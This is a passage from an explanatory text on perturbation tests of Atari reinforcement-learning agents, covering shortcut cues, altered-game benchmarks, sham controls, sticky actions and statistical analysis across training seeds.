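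The altered games were also new to people, but most people played them well. One view is that an agent's failure in these games counts against its strategy, even though it wasn't trained on them, because a strategy that fits what the game requires should work there too. Similarly, we would doubt that a driver understood roads if they could handle moving traffic but not parked cars.

The argument for the other explanation is that training adjusts a network's output for the pictures it receives but does not ensure sensible output for others. In normal Freeway, the cars move between the four stacked pictures that the agent receives. When the cars stop, they are in the same place in all four, which the agent would rarely if ever have seen in training. An agent could have learned to use the right cues, each car's distance and speed, and still respond badly to a speed of zero.

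Waiting for cars is also a good rule in the game the agent trained on. It fails with stopped cars because training never required an exception for them. Calling this a wrong reason seems harsh, since a cautious pedestrian follows the same rule and differs mainly in knowing when to stop waiting.

The two explanations can both be true of the same agent. The scores show that these agents had not learned anything general enough to cover the altered games. Showing that they had learned a shortcut also requires identifying the cue they relied on. In Pong, a readable decision tree had already suggested the opponent's paddle, and an experiment then tested that claim. In Kangaroo, the source of the agents' points is a good guess. For most of the other games, the study reports a score but identifies no cue, so the shortcut explanation is still a hypothesis.

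### Shifting the whole picture

An agent can do badly even when all the usual cues are still in place, as an experiment from October 2026 shows. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 13 games for 40 million frames, with five seeds each. They then moved the whole picture slightly within its frame, trimming only the empty border. The objects kept their shapes, colours and distances from each other, and the game itself ran as before. A person would barely notice this pixel perturbation, although the researchers did not test people. They could shift the picture in only ten of the games because it fills the entire frame in the other three.

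PPO agents that learned from the screen fell from 578 points to 22 in Amidar and from 1,644 to 277 in Alien. To summarise all ten games, Derstroff and colleagues calculated the share of performance that an agent retained:

ϱ = (r_altered − r_min) / (r_original − r_min)

Here r is the agent's score and r_min is the lowest possible score in that game. In Pong, the screen-based agents fell from 17 to −19. The lowest possible score is −21, so they retained (−19 + 21) / (17 + 21) = 5% of their performance. Across the ten games, they lost 88%.

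The researchers compared them with agents that receive a list of objects. Some of these agents received each object's position on the screen, (x, y), while others received its position relative to an anchor object, usually the player. If p_i is the position of object i and p_a is the position of the anchor, the relative position is p_i − p_a. When the whole picture moves by b, this becomes

(p_i + b) − (p_a + b) = p_i − p_a

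The shift cancels out, so the agent's input is unchanged. An enemy 15 pixels to the player's right is still 15 pixels to the right.

| Game | Screen image | Objects, screen positions | Objects, relative positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 578 → 22 | 255 → 91 | 347 → 305 |
| Alien | 1,644 → 277 | 748 → 584 | 1,658 → 1,613 |
| Breakout | 205 → 9 | 131 → 95 | 193 → 183 |
| Pong | 17 → −19 | 18 → −9 | 18 → 18 |

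Both kinds of object-based agent in this table use the same simple network design. Agents given objects' screen positions lost 44% of their performance overall, compared with 5% for those given relative positions. With a transformer, which compares all the objects with each other, the losses were 50% and about 1% respectively.

The stability of the relative-position agents is not evidence of what they learned, because their input could not change. The small differences are due to chance. These agents were also not always better players. In normal Amidar, they scored 347 with the simple network and 195 with the transformer, compared with 578 for the screen-based agents. Their scores also dropped in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, from 3,643 to 241 with the simple network.

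The Pong agents with screen positions had an exact list of objects, so trouble recognizing objects cannot explain why their score fell from 18 to −9. They had tied their actions to particular places on the screen. Nothing in training penalized this, because the picture was always in the same position. The Toybox agents that sent the ball to the same parts of the Breakout screen, whatever the wall looked like, may have done something similar.

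The agents collapsed even though every object was visible and in its normal arrangement, which weakens the case for automatically attributing a collapse to a missing or misleading object. If the same agent would fail after almost any shift of the picture, its failure in an altered game is weak evidence about the opponent, the cars or the monkeys in particular. Relying on the fixed screen position could also be called a shortcut, since that position goes together with success in training and the game does not require it.

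### Newer tests on altered games

Derstroff and colleagues also tested their agents on ten HackAtari variations, one for each of ten games. Their screen-based PPO agents lost only 7% overall, which seems to contradict the large falls of 2025. Most of the variations were different, however. Four appeared in both studies:

| Variation | PPO, 2025 study | PPO, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar, enemies look like pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 578 → 591 |
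| Boxing, players switch positions | 99 → 57 | 92 → 91 |
| Frostbite, ice floes still and in line | 301 → 9 | 285 → 46 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, maze of level 2 | 7,225 → 326 | 3,907 → 466 |

The studies agree on three of these. The pigs did not lower the agents' scores, while the still ice floes and the new maze made them collapse both times. Only the Boxing results clearly differ. The small overall loss in 2026 therefore comes mostly from the choice of variations, and partly from the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest quarter of results. Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man make up a fifth of the results, so nearly all of their collapses probably fall within that quarter. A plain average of the ten retained shares, calculated from the published scores, gives a loss of about 18%.

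The Pong result is harder to reconcile with earlier work. With the opponent hidden, the screen-based agents scored 17, the same as in the normal game, whereas PPO agents in the 2024 experiment dropped to about the level of random play. The newer agents had trained for twice as many frames and had five seeds instead of three, but neither difference obviously explains the discrepancy. The new result does show that PPO agents can learn Pong from the screen without depending on the opponent's paddle.

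The scores of object-based agents given screen positions fell to about −20 when the opponent disappeared, while agents given relative positions kept their scores. This may be because relative positions directly give the distance between the ball and the agent's own paddle. An agent given screen positions has to work out that distance from two separate numbers, and following the opponent may be easier to learn than doing this.

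The results in Freeway were similarly split. In a version called "stop all cars tunnel", the screen-based agents and both kinds of relative-position agent scored 32, the same as in the normal game. The simple network with screen positions fell from 31 to 0. The name suggests that the cars leave a clear path, so this result does not show that the newer screen-based agents would have coped with the 2025 version with stopped cars.

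In the JAXtari paper, also from October 2026, Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents on a wider range of changes. The agents trained on the 15 unmodified benchmark games and then played the modified versions without further training. Their performance usually fell and rarely improved. Even some simplifications and visual changes that left the gameplay intact made the agents fail.

The researchers also report the absolute size of each change and treat values well above zero as a sign of consistent collapses. The signed changes are the real evidence for a fall, because absolute values can't be negative, so chance differences between games would push their average above zero even if the modifications had no effect.

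No people played the modified JAXtari games, so the simplification argument applies only where a change obviously makes the game easier. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some of their modifications alter the goal, the difficulty or the best way to play. For example, if a modification turns a bonus into a penalty, an agent that still collects it is following the old rules correctly. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, movement and rewards separately, and keeping simplifications apart from harder versions.

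## Experimental controls that a perturbation test needs

When an agent scores lower in an altered game, it may have relied on what the researcher altered. But the game may have become harder, the edit may have had side effects, the network may respond badly to any unusual picture, or the agent may not be typical of its kind. An experimental control is an extra condition or measurement that rules out one of these rival explanations.

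In Pong, for example, a researcher might test whether PPO agents trained on the ordinary game rely on the opponent's paddle to return the ball. Earlier experiments hid or froze that paddle. A cleaner test changes only the picture. While the ball travels towards the agent, software draws the opponent's paddle 40 pixels above or below its true height, and the game itself runs as before. The software applies this target perturbation to a random half of the ball's approaches. If it perturbed every approach, the agent might miss every ball and lose 21–0 whether its reliance was moderate or total.

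The same agents also play under a sham perturbation, an equally large change to something that, according to the claim, they don't use. In this example, the software moves a digit of the score display.

### Predictions written in advance

People can explain almost any result once they have seen it, so the researcher should write down what each explanation predicts before running any games.

| Explanation | Score under the sham | Score under the target | Agent's paddle under the target |
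|---|---|---|---|
| It relies on the opponent's paddle | about normal | low | misses on the side where the opponent appears |
| It follows the ball | about normal | about normal | meets the ball |
| Any odd picture upsets it | low | low | misses on either side |
| It replays a fixed series of moves | about normal | about normal | makes its usual moves |

The score can't separate the second explanation from the fourth, so the plan needs another condition for that, such as randomly repeated actions.

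The plan should also fix the number of agents and games, the main measure, and the smallest effect that will count as reliance, say 10 points. Otherwise the researcher could keep adding games until a difference appears, or switch to whichever measure shows one.

### Checking what the change altered

An edit to the game can have side effects that could lower the score on their own. To check for them, the researcher starts two copies of the game from the same saved state, turns on the target perturbation in only one, and sends both the same joystick actions. The ball, the score and the true paddle heights should match at every step. The images should differ only at the opponent's true paddle position and at the position where the software has drawn the paddle.

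A game-state perturbation needs a different check, because later states are supposed to differ. The researcher compares the stored variables immediately after the edit, then watches a few more steps to see whether the edit lasts. In Amidar, enemies follow a timetable, so an enemy that has been moved returns to its scheduled position at once.

Witty and colleagues recommend changing one variable at a time for this reason. But when an agent takes over halfway through a person's game, the player, the enemies and the filled lines have all changed at once.

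### A sham of the same size

A sham perturbation changes a part of the picture that shouldn't matter for play, to measure how much harm comes from altering the picture at all. It should match the target perturbation in size and timing. Pong's paddle is 16 pixels high, and if it is 4 pixels wide, moving it by 40 pixels changes 2 × 16 × 4 = 128 pixels, half at the old position and half at the new one. For the sham, the researcher can slide a score digit sideways until about 128 pixels have changed, during the same approaches of the ball as the paddle move.

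Changing the same number of pixels in the score display isn't a sufficient control, because the display is far from the play and a misplaced paddle might disrupt the agent more than a misplaced digit. A useful second sham moves the same paddle by the same 40 pixels, but only while the ball is travelling away from the agent. The image is just as unusual, but the agent has the ball's whole return flight to recover. If this sham doesn't hurt performance and the target perturbation does, a misplaced paddle is not disruptive in itself.

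In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested methods that rank pixels by their importance to an image classifier. They removed the top-ranked pixels and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing pixels chosen at random or by a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network. Many popular methods did no better than random choice. Without the random comparison, the loss of accuracy would have looked like evidence that the methods worked.

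### How unfamiliar the picture is to the network

Two changes of 128 pixels can still be very different for the network. Witty and colleagues' comparison of hidden activity in Amidar suggests a rough way to measure this. One simple version is

D(s) = min ‖h(s) − h(s′)‖

where h(s) is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer when it receives picture s, and s′ ranges over a large sample of pictures from training. D is small if the network has responded in nearly the same way to some training picture. If the target pictures have much larger distances than the sham pictures, unfamiliarity remains a possible explanation for the fall in score.

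The measure has a serious weakness, because the hidden layer belongs to the agent under test. If the agent relies on the opponent's paddle, moving the paddle will change its response, and this can increase D. Adjusting the sham until its distances match might therefore remove the effect of the reliance that the researcher is trying to detect.

A small distance between two situations in a network's hidden layer could also indicate a problem. Witty and colleagues point out that a network could play badly because it confuses situations that differ in important ways. Its hidden-layer activations would be almost identical in two such situations.

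### Showing that the altered game can be played

The target perturbation might make Pong harder for any player. One way to rule this out is to test a scripted player, a few lines of code that keep the paddle level with the ball. If the script succeeds, the perturbed game can still be won. If it does so by finding the ball in the altered picture rather than reading the ball's position from the game's memory, its success also shows that the picture contains enough information to win.

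People can serve the same purpose, as they did for the simplified games, but they also learn while they play. Benchmark agents, which are trained with the target perturbation on from the start, are more similar to the agents under test.

Their score also gives a scale for the original agent's score:

share retained = (agent − random play) / (benchmark − random play)

Suppose an agent scores −12 under the target perturbation, a benchmark agent scores 16 and random play scores −20.7. The agent retains (−12 + 20.7) / (16 + 20.7) = 24% of the attainable improvement over random play.

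A high benchmark score proves that the game is playable, but a low score may only reflect a failed training run, as perhaps with the 14% in Amidar. Training several agents is therefore safer.

### Agents whose cue is known

If the test finds nothing, the agents may not rely on the opponent's paddle, or the test may be too weak to detect that they do. To tell which, the researcher needs an agent known to rely on the paddle. The hint-pixel agents served the same purpose for saliency maps. In Pong, the researcher could train an agent with the ball hidden whenever it approaches, so that the opponent's paddle is the best remaining guide. If this agent learns to return the ball and then plays just as well under the target perturbation, the test can't detect reliance on the paddle.

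The opposite check uses agents that can't rely on the cue, such as Pong agents trained without the opponent in their input. If software hides the opponent during both training and testing, the target perturbation doesn't change the agent's input, so the cue-specific effect should be zero apart from chance. A large effect would point to an error in the software.

Scripted players can do both jobs without any training. A script can aim its paddle at a weighted mixture of the ball's height and the opponent's on-screen height, as in the earlier Pong formula. Running it with opponent weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 shows how much reliance on the opponent the test can detect. But a script isn't sensitive to unusual images the way a neural network is, so it can't replace the sham.

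### Weaker and stronger changes

With only one size of change, steady reliance on a cue can look the same as a breakdown. Several sizes help to tell them apart. These invented measurements show how far an agent's paddle moves when the software displaces the opponent's paddle, with the ball's path unchanged:

| Opponent's paddle displaced by | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
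| Agent's paddle moves by | 0 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 11.8 pixels |

The best-fitting straight line through zero has a slope of Σxy / Σx² = 631 / 2,125 = 0.30, where x is the displacement and y is the agent's response. The response is proportional to the displacement, as expected if the agent gives the opponent's paddle a weight of about 0.3 when choosing its own position. An agent that was only disrupted by unfamiliar images might not respond to displacements of up to 10 pixels, then move erratically in both directions at larger ones.

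The sham perturbation should come in the same range of sizes as the real one. Altered games often lack such a scale. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that their collection has no standard measure of difficulty, which makes the size of a performance drop hard to interpret.

### Measures besides the score

A score can stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes, or fall for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested. In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from enemy fire under three shields. Tosch and colleagues removed two of them to see whether an agent would spend more time under the remaining one. They repeated this so that each shield was the remaining one in turn, and also ran games with all three shields and with none.

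The score would have been a poor guide, because even random actions do fairly well in this version of the game. The experiment therefore also recorded the agent's horizontal position. The agent's preferred places did not seem to change in any condition, so the test gave no sign that it was seeking shelter.

In the Pong test, the most useful measurement is the position of the agent's paddle when the ball arrives. The researcher can also compare the agent's miss rate on altered approaches with its miss rate on ordinary approaches in the same games.

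Researchers sometimes don't know which behaviour to record. *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (2021) describes a general measure of playstyle, which sorts screens into a limited number of types and compares what two players do in the types they both encounter. The study tested how accurately the measure could match play to the agent that produced it, using 20 agents (five seeds for each of four algorithms) in each of seven Atari games. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the same kind of test with about a million (2²⁰) possible screen types. Such a measure could show that an agent plays differently under the target and sham perturbations, but researchers would still have to find out how.

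### Sticky actions

Without added randomness, most games in the Arcade Learning Environment always start in the same state and respond to the same actions in the same way. A frozen agent that always takes its highest-valued action will then play the same game every time, so running thirty games gives no more information than running one.

This also lets an agent succeed by memorising moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* demonstrates this with the Brute, an algorithm that stores the sequences of moves it has tried and repeats the best one, with occasional random changes. The paper reports that in an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

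The remedy is sticky actions. At each frame, the game executes

- the agent's chosen action, with probability 1 − ς
- the action it executed in the previous frame, with probability ς

The usual value of ς is 0.25. A new action then starts k frames late with probability (1 − ς)ςᵏ, which is 75% for no delay, 19% for one frame and 5% for two. (The paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς the other way round, which would make the average delay three frames instead of a third of a frame.) These small delays ruin a memorised sequence but hardly affect an agent that responds to the screen:

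| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Starting each game with a random number of idle steps is a weaker remedy. It has no effect in Freeway, and once the idle steps end, every game is as predictable as before, so algorithms like the Brute still do well.

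If the agents trained without sticky actions, adding them is itself a perturbation. A researcher who adds them should use them in every condition, including the unaltered game, so that they don't distort the comparison between the target and the sham.

### Paired games

Some starting positions are easier than others, and chance can give one condition more of the easy ones. To prevent this, the researcher saves a set of game states and starts one sham game and one target game from each. Both games should also use the same sequence of random numbers for the sticky actions. The two games will still diverge once the agent makes a different move in one of them.

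Pairing makes the comparison more precise. If scores have a standard deviation σ in each condition and a correlation ρ within pairs, the difference has a standard deviation of

√(2σ²(1 − ρ))

If scores have a standard deviation of σ = 8 points in each condition and a correlation of ρ = 0.72 between paired games, the standard deviation of the score difference is 6.0 points. For unpaired games it is 11.3 points, so the researcher would need about three and a half times as many games for the same precision.

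*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes how scores from different starting states are not comparable. An agent that takes over late in a game of Pong, for example, can no longer win by 21 points. Pairing also helps with this problem. Both games in a pair start with the same points already decided, so the difference between their scores is easier to interpret.

### The effect in ten agents

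For each trained agent i, the cue-specific effect is

dᵢ = average score under the sham − average score under the target

Suppose ten agents, trained from different seeds, each play 30 pairs of games. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Agent | Unaltered game | Sham | Target | Cue-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | −12 | 29 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | −9 | 25 |
| 3 | 19 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
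| 4 | 18 | 15 | −15 | 30 |
| 5 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 6 | 19 | 18 | −6 | 24 |
| 7 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| 8 | 18 | 16 | −13 | 29 |
| 9 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 18 | 17 | −8 | 25 |
| Average | 17.5 | 15.3 | −1.7 | 17.0 |

Agent 9's score falls by 13 points when the opponent's paddle is altered, but it also falls by 10 points when only a score digit moves, so just 3 points of the drop are specific to the paddle. Without the digit change as a sham control, the full drop would look like reliance on the opponent.

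The ten effects have a mean of 17 points and a standard deviation of s = 13.1. The standard error is s/√n = 13.1/√10 = 4.1. Student's t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.26 for ten agents, so the 95% interval is 17 ± 9.4, or about 8 to 26 points.

The 30 games by agent 1 are all evidence about agent 1, and they don't show what another training run would have produced. Treating the 300 pairs of games as 300 separate observations therefore makes the interval six times too narrow. If the differences within each agent have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard deviation of all 300 differences is 13.8, the standard error is 13.8/√300 = 0.8, and the interval is about 15 to 19 points.

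The correct standard error has two parts:

SE² = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(n · m)

Here σ_b is the spread of the true effects between agents, σ_w is the spread within an agent, n is the number of agents and m is the number of pairs per agent. Playing more games per agent shrinks only the second term. Raising m from 30 to 3,000 would reduce the standard error from 4.14 to 4.12. Training twenty agents and playing 15 pairs with each would reduce the standard error to 2.9 with the same number of games as the original design.

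Games are the right unit of analysis for a claim about one particular agent. Agent 5's effect of 3 points has a standard error of 6/√30 = 1.1 and an interval of about 1 to 5. The opponent's paddle probably affects that agent slightly, but by less than the 10 points the plan required.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about seeds, calling a result from only one seed "an anecdote". It lists many reasons training runs differ, including the initial weights, the agent's exploration and small irregularities in how graphics processors calculate. Even the same seed may not produce the same agent twice because of these irregularities, so researchers should save and publish the trained networks.

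### Averages that fit no agent

The average effect of 17 points describes these ten agents poorly, because six have effects of 24 to 30 points and four have effects of 0 to 3.

Real agents can be just as varied. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained ten agents for each combination of three algorithms and five Atari games, then recorded 100 games from each. In Q\*bert, the A2C agents' scores formed two clusters, and their mean of 2,425 was among the least common scores. The PPO2 agents' scores in Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible on the first wall. Clary and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the distribution of scores instead of a single average.

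They also warn against testing only the best agent. Suppose ten agents are equally good, and each one's measured average has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the ten averages will be about 3 points too high by luck, so that agent's score will probably fall by about 3 points when the researcher tests it again, even if nothing has changed. Testing all ten avoids this, as does measuring the chosen agent's normal score again in new games.

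Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that this measure varies much less between small samples of runs than the median does. In the Pong example, the mean without the two lowest and two highest effects is 109/6 = 18.2.

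That measure is better for comparing algorithms across many games than for testing strategies. If only two of the ten agents relied on the opponent, the measure would exclude both.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value, which works better here. Six of the ten agents show an effect above the planned threshold of 10 points. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval of 26% to 88% for the share of all agents trained this way that would exceed the threshold, so the researcher can conclude that some such agents rely on the opponent, but not that most do.

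### Intervals from a handful of agents

A bootstrap interval doesn't assume that the effects follow a bell curve. The researcher draws ten agents at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and averages their effects. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Drawing separate games instead of whole agents would repeat the error of treating the 300 observations as independent.

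For the invented effects, the bootstrap interval runs from about 9 to about 25 points, slightly narrower than the interval from Student's t. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but notes that it generally needs more data to give tight intervals. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs and good with ten, but they pooled scores from 26 games and caution that the method is less useful for a single game with few runs. With one game and ten agents, both intervals are worth calculating.

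Recent practice has moved toward interval estimates. For example, *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports interquartile means over seeds with bootstrap intervals from 2,000 draws, and uses the bootstrap to test differences between methods. A strategy test also needs an interval for the difference between the sham and the target. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap ignores the information from pairing them.

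Many of the Atari experiments used only three seeds. If the researcher had trained only agents 1 to 3, the average effect would have been 18.7 points with a 95% interval from −18 to 55, which is too wide to show whether the effect was positive or negative. Three agents are more informative when they agree. Blüml and colleagues argue that three agents with 30 games each are enough to establish consistent collapses, and that is reasonable for estimating the average size of a large collapse. But even if all three agents rely on a cue, the share of agents that would do so in general could be as low as 37% with 95% confidence, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. If ten out of ten do, this lower limit rises to 74%.

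### Testing several cues

A researcher who tests many cues will sometimes find an effect by chance. If the agents use none of 20 cues and each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends two possible corrections. One is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a false positive by the number of tests. With five cues, the permitted risk for each test is 1%, so each interval has to be a 99% interval. For the ten agents in the example, this widens the interval to about 4 to 30 points, which still excludes zero.

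The other correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the positive results. The usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, puts the p-values in ascending order and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) · q

where m is the number of tests and q is the acceptable share of errors. The k smallest p-values then count as positive results. Suppose five cues have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.30, and q is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three cues pass. Only one passes with the Bonferroni correction. The stricter method makes sense when a false claim would be costly, and the other when the aim is to choose cues for further tests.

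The same problem arises when a researcher tries several measures of behaviour or several sizes of change. It helps to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

### Training again without the cue

Another common experiment trains new agents without the cue. This instead tests whether an agent needs the cue to learn the game.

Hooker and colleagues developed this retraining control for image classifiers. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, the accuracy of a classifier trained on complete pictures fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the pictures, not from a lack of information in the remaining pixels. For the same reason, if a frozen agent's performance collapses when a cue is removed, that doesn't show the cue was indispensable.

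But retraining can't show what the original network used, as one of their own examples illustrates. They generated data with 16 inputs,

x = a · z/10 + d · η + ε/10

where the task is to tell whether z is positive, η and ε are random noise, and a is zero for all but the first four inputs. Removing the other twelve inputs quickly damaged a model that had already been fitted, but did no harm if they fitted a new model afterwards. Hooker and colleagues regard the damage to the fitted model as misleading, because the twelve inputs contain no information about z.

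The twelve inputs were still useful to the fitted model. The noise η is much larger than the signal z/10, and the model could use those inputs to determine η and subtract it. A new model can do this with the first four inputs alone, so the twelve inputs were unnecessary, but the original model very probably relied on them.

The same goes for the Pong agents trained without the opponent. Their success shows that an agent doesn't need the opponent's position, but the original agents may still have used it.

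Retraining is also a less reliable way to rank saliency methods than it first appeared. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed saliency maps in ways that could not add information about the network. This often improved the maps' results on Hooker and colleagues' test, which tends to favour blurry maps.

### Agents with memory

Altering a single frame can affect an agent with a memory layer long after the frames return to normal. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated changes to such agents.

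The Pong design alters a random half of the ball's approaches, so an agent with memory might play an ordinary approach badly because of the altered one before it. With such an agent, the researcher should instead run each condition in separate games and reset the memory at the start of each game. If a game starts from a saved state, the researcher has to save and restore the agent's memory along with the game. Otherwise the agent starts in the middle of a rally with an empty memory or with memories of a different game.

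Agents without a memory layer have the same problem on a much smaller scale, because they receive the latest four frames at once. When the software first displaces the opponent's paddle, three of the four frames still show it in its true position, so the paddle seems to jump. The old frames are gone after three more decisions. The sham should start just as abruptly, so that the jump can't explain any difference between the sham's effect and the real perturbation's.

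### A checklist

| Control | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Write down the predictions, main measure, sample size and smallest effect of interest | The researcher chose the explanation or the measure after seeing the results |
| Send the same actions to an altered and an unaltered copy and compare their variables | The edit changed something else as well, or didn't last |
| Run a sham of the same size at the same times | Any change to the picture upsets the network |
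| Compare distances in the last hidden layer, as a rough guide only | The target pictures were far stranger to the network than the sham pictures |
| Have a script, people or several benchmark agents play the altered game | The altered game is harder or impossible |
| Test agents that must use the cue and agents that can't | The test misses real reliance, or finds it everywhere |
| Use several sizes of change | The agent broke down at a single extreme setting |
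| Record positions and actions as well as scores | The score moved, or stayed the same, for an unrelated reason |
| Use sticky actions in every condition | The agent replays memorised moves, or all its games are identical |
| Start the sham and target games from the same saved states | One condition had easier starting positions |
| Train at least ten agents, test all of them and calculate intervals over agents | The result comes from one unusual or lucky training run |
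| Publish every agent's effect | The average hides two or more different strategies |
| Correct for the number of cues and measures | One of many comparisons succeeded by chance |
| Keep retrained agents separate from frozen ones | A cue that agents can learn without is mistaken for one that the original agent ignored |
| Give agents with memory fresh games and restore their memory with the saved state | An earlier change is still affecting the agent |

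## What a changed or unchanged result shows about the agent

Good controls can show that a perturbation changed how an agent plays. What the change implies about the agent's strategy depends on the kind of perturbation.

If removing a cue makes the agent play worse, the cue was necessary in the situations tested. Moving a cue while leaving everything else in place shows whether it can direct the agent's action. If the action follows the cue, the cue was sufficient to change it, given the rest of the scene.

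Neither a changed nor an unchanged result identifies the agent's whole strategy. Suppose a Seaquest agent surfaces whenever a researcher empties its oxygen bar. The agent evidently uses the bar, but the test doesn't show how it chooses targets or whether it would still surface with an enemy overhead.

The agent may also be responding to a different cue than the researcher thinks. Atrey and colleagues warn that the concepts a network has learned may differ from the objects defined in the game. For example, moving the opponent's paddle in Pong also moves its top edge and changes its distance from the ball, and the agent may be responding to only one of these.

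| Result | What it supports | Readings still open |
|---|---|---|
| Play gets worse without the cue | The agent needed the cue in those situations | The picture was too unfamiliar, or the edit removed something else as well |
| Play stays the same without the cue | The agent did not need the cue in those situations | Another cue took over, or the measure was too coarse |
| The action follows the cue when only the cue moves | The cue can direct that action | Other cues can direct it too, or the agent uses only one property of the object |
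| The action changes but does not follow the cue | The agent is sensitive to the change | The edit disrupted the network, or the agent uses the cue in a more complicated way |
| The action does not change when only the cue moves | The cue did not direct that action by itself | The agent acts only when two cues agree, or the move was too small |
| The score falls but the recorded behaviour does not change | The same behaviour now earns less | Something the researcher did not record has changed |
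| The behaviour changes but the score does not | The agent is sensitive to the change | The game is so easy that many ways of playing score equally well |

### An unchanged result: removing shields in Space Invaders

Results that show no change are the easiest to misread. In the Toybox shield test by Tosch and colleagues, the agent's preferred positions in Space Invaders did not appear to change no matter which shields were left, even when there were none. The paper does not say which algorithm trained the agent.

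The simplest reading is that the agent ignores the shields. The games without shields support this, because an agent that steered towards shelter should have spent its time elsewhere in those games.

Another reading is that the agent takes up these positions out of habit. On this reading too, the trained agent ignores the shields, but they may have shaped its habit during training. The agent may have lost fewer lives in places where a shield happened to protect it, and so learned to stay there without learning to recognise a shield. A researcher could test this by training new agents without shields. If they settled in other places, the shields probably shaped the original agent's habit.

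The game may also be too easy to reveal a difference. Even random moves score fairly well, so an agent has little reason to learn to take cover. Tosch and colleagues suggest elsewhere in their paper that progressively harder versions of a game can separate competing explanations of an agent's behaviour. More accurate enemy fire would make the shields more useful, but an agent that never learned to use them still wouldn't.

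The measure could also have missed the agent's use of the shields. The researchers added up the steps that the agent spent at each horizontal position, which shows where it was but not when. Suppose an agent spends 30% of its time under a shield and is there for 80% of the shots that come down near it. If it stopped reacting to shots but still spent 30% of its time there, the total would be the same. Comparing its position when a shot is approaching with its position at other times would reveal the difference.

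"Did not appear to change" is a judgment from a chart. An estimate of the change with a confidence interval would be firmer. Suppose an agent spends 20% of its time under the middle shield in the normal game and 21% when that is the only shield left. If the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to +4 percentage points, the researcher can rule out a shift of 10 points. If it runs from −15 to +17, the test shows very little, because a 10-point shift in either direction is still plausible.

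### Shields shifted by one or three pixels

Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari to shift the shields in the original game to the right by one or three pixels, rather than remove them. They describe this change as often unnoticeable to people. The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of its advantage over random play each player kept after the three-pixel shift.

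| Player | Normal game | Shifted by 1 pixel | Shifted by 3 pixels | Advantage kept at 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 | 9% |
| M-DQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 | 11% |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 | 30% |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 | 71% |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 | 81% |
| People | 238 | not tested | 287 | 161% |
| Random play | 138 | 118 | 126 | |

The three-pixel shift clearly hurt the performance of DQN and the two agents related to it. For PPO and IMPALA, the 95% confidence intervals overlap with those for the normal game, so their smaller drops could be due to chance. With the one-pixel shift, only the DQN intervals do not overlap, and the gap between them is three points.

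These effects are surprisingly large for such a small edit. The usual software shrinks the screen from 160 pixels wide to 84, so a three-pixel shift moves the shields by about 1.6 pixels in the picture the network receives. A one-pixel shift moves them by about half a pixel, which mostly changes the shades of grey along their edges.

The two experiments need not contradict each other, even though one agent carried on as usual when all its shields were gone and others scored far worse when theirs moved slightly. Tosch and colleagues' conclusion is about position, while Blüml and colleagues measured score, and an agent can lose points without changing where it goes.

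An agent might always fire from a spot just beside a shield. In the original game, shields stop the player's shots as well as the enemy's, so if the shield moves three pixels towards that spot, it may start blocking the agent's shots. The agent's score would then fall even though its positions were the same as before and it had never responded to the shields on the screen, because its success depended on where the shields stood.

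The shift could also have changed the network's output. An agent that has learned exact pixel patterns may move or fire badly when the edges of the shields are in slightly different places. The published scores are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

An editable game could separate them, because the shields on the screen need not match the shields in the game:

- Software draws the shields three pixels to the right but leaves them where they were in the game. If the score falls, the altered picture affects the agent's choices.
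- Software moves the shields in the game but draws them in their old places. If the score falls, the agent's usual moves no longer suit the game.

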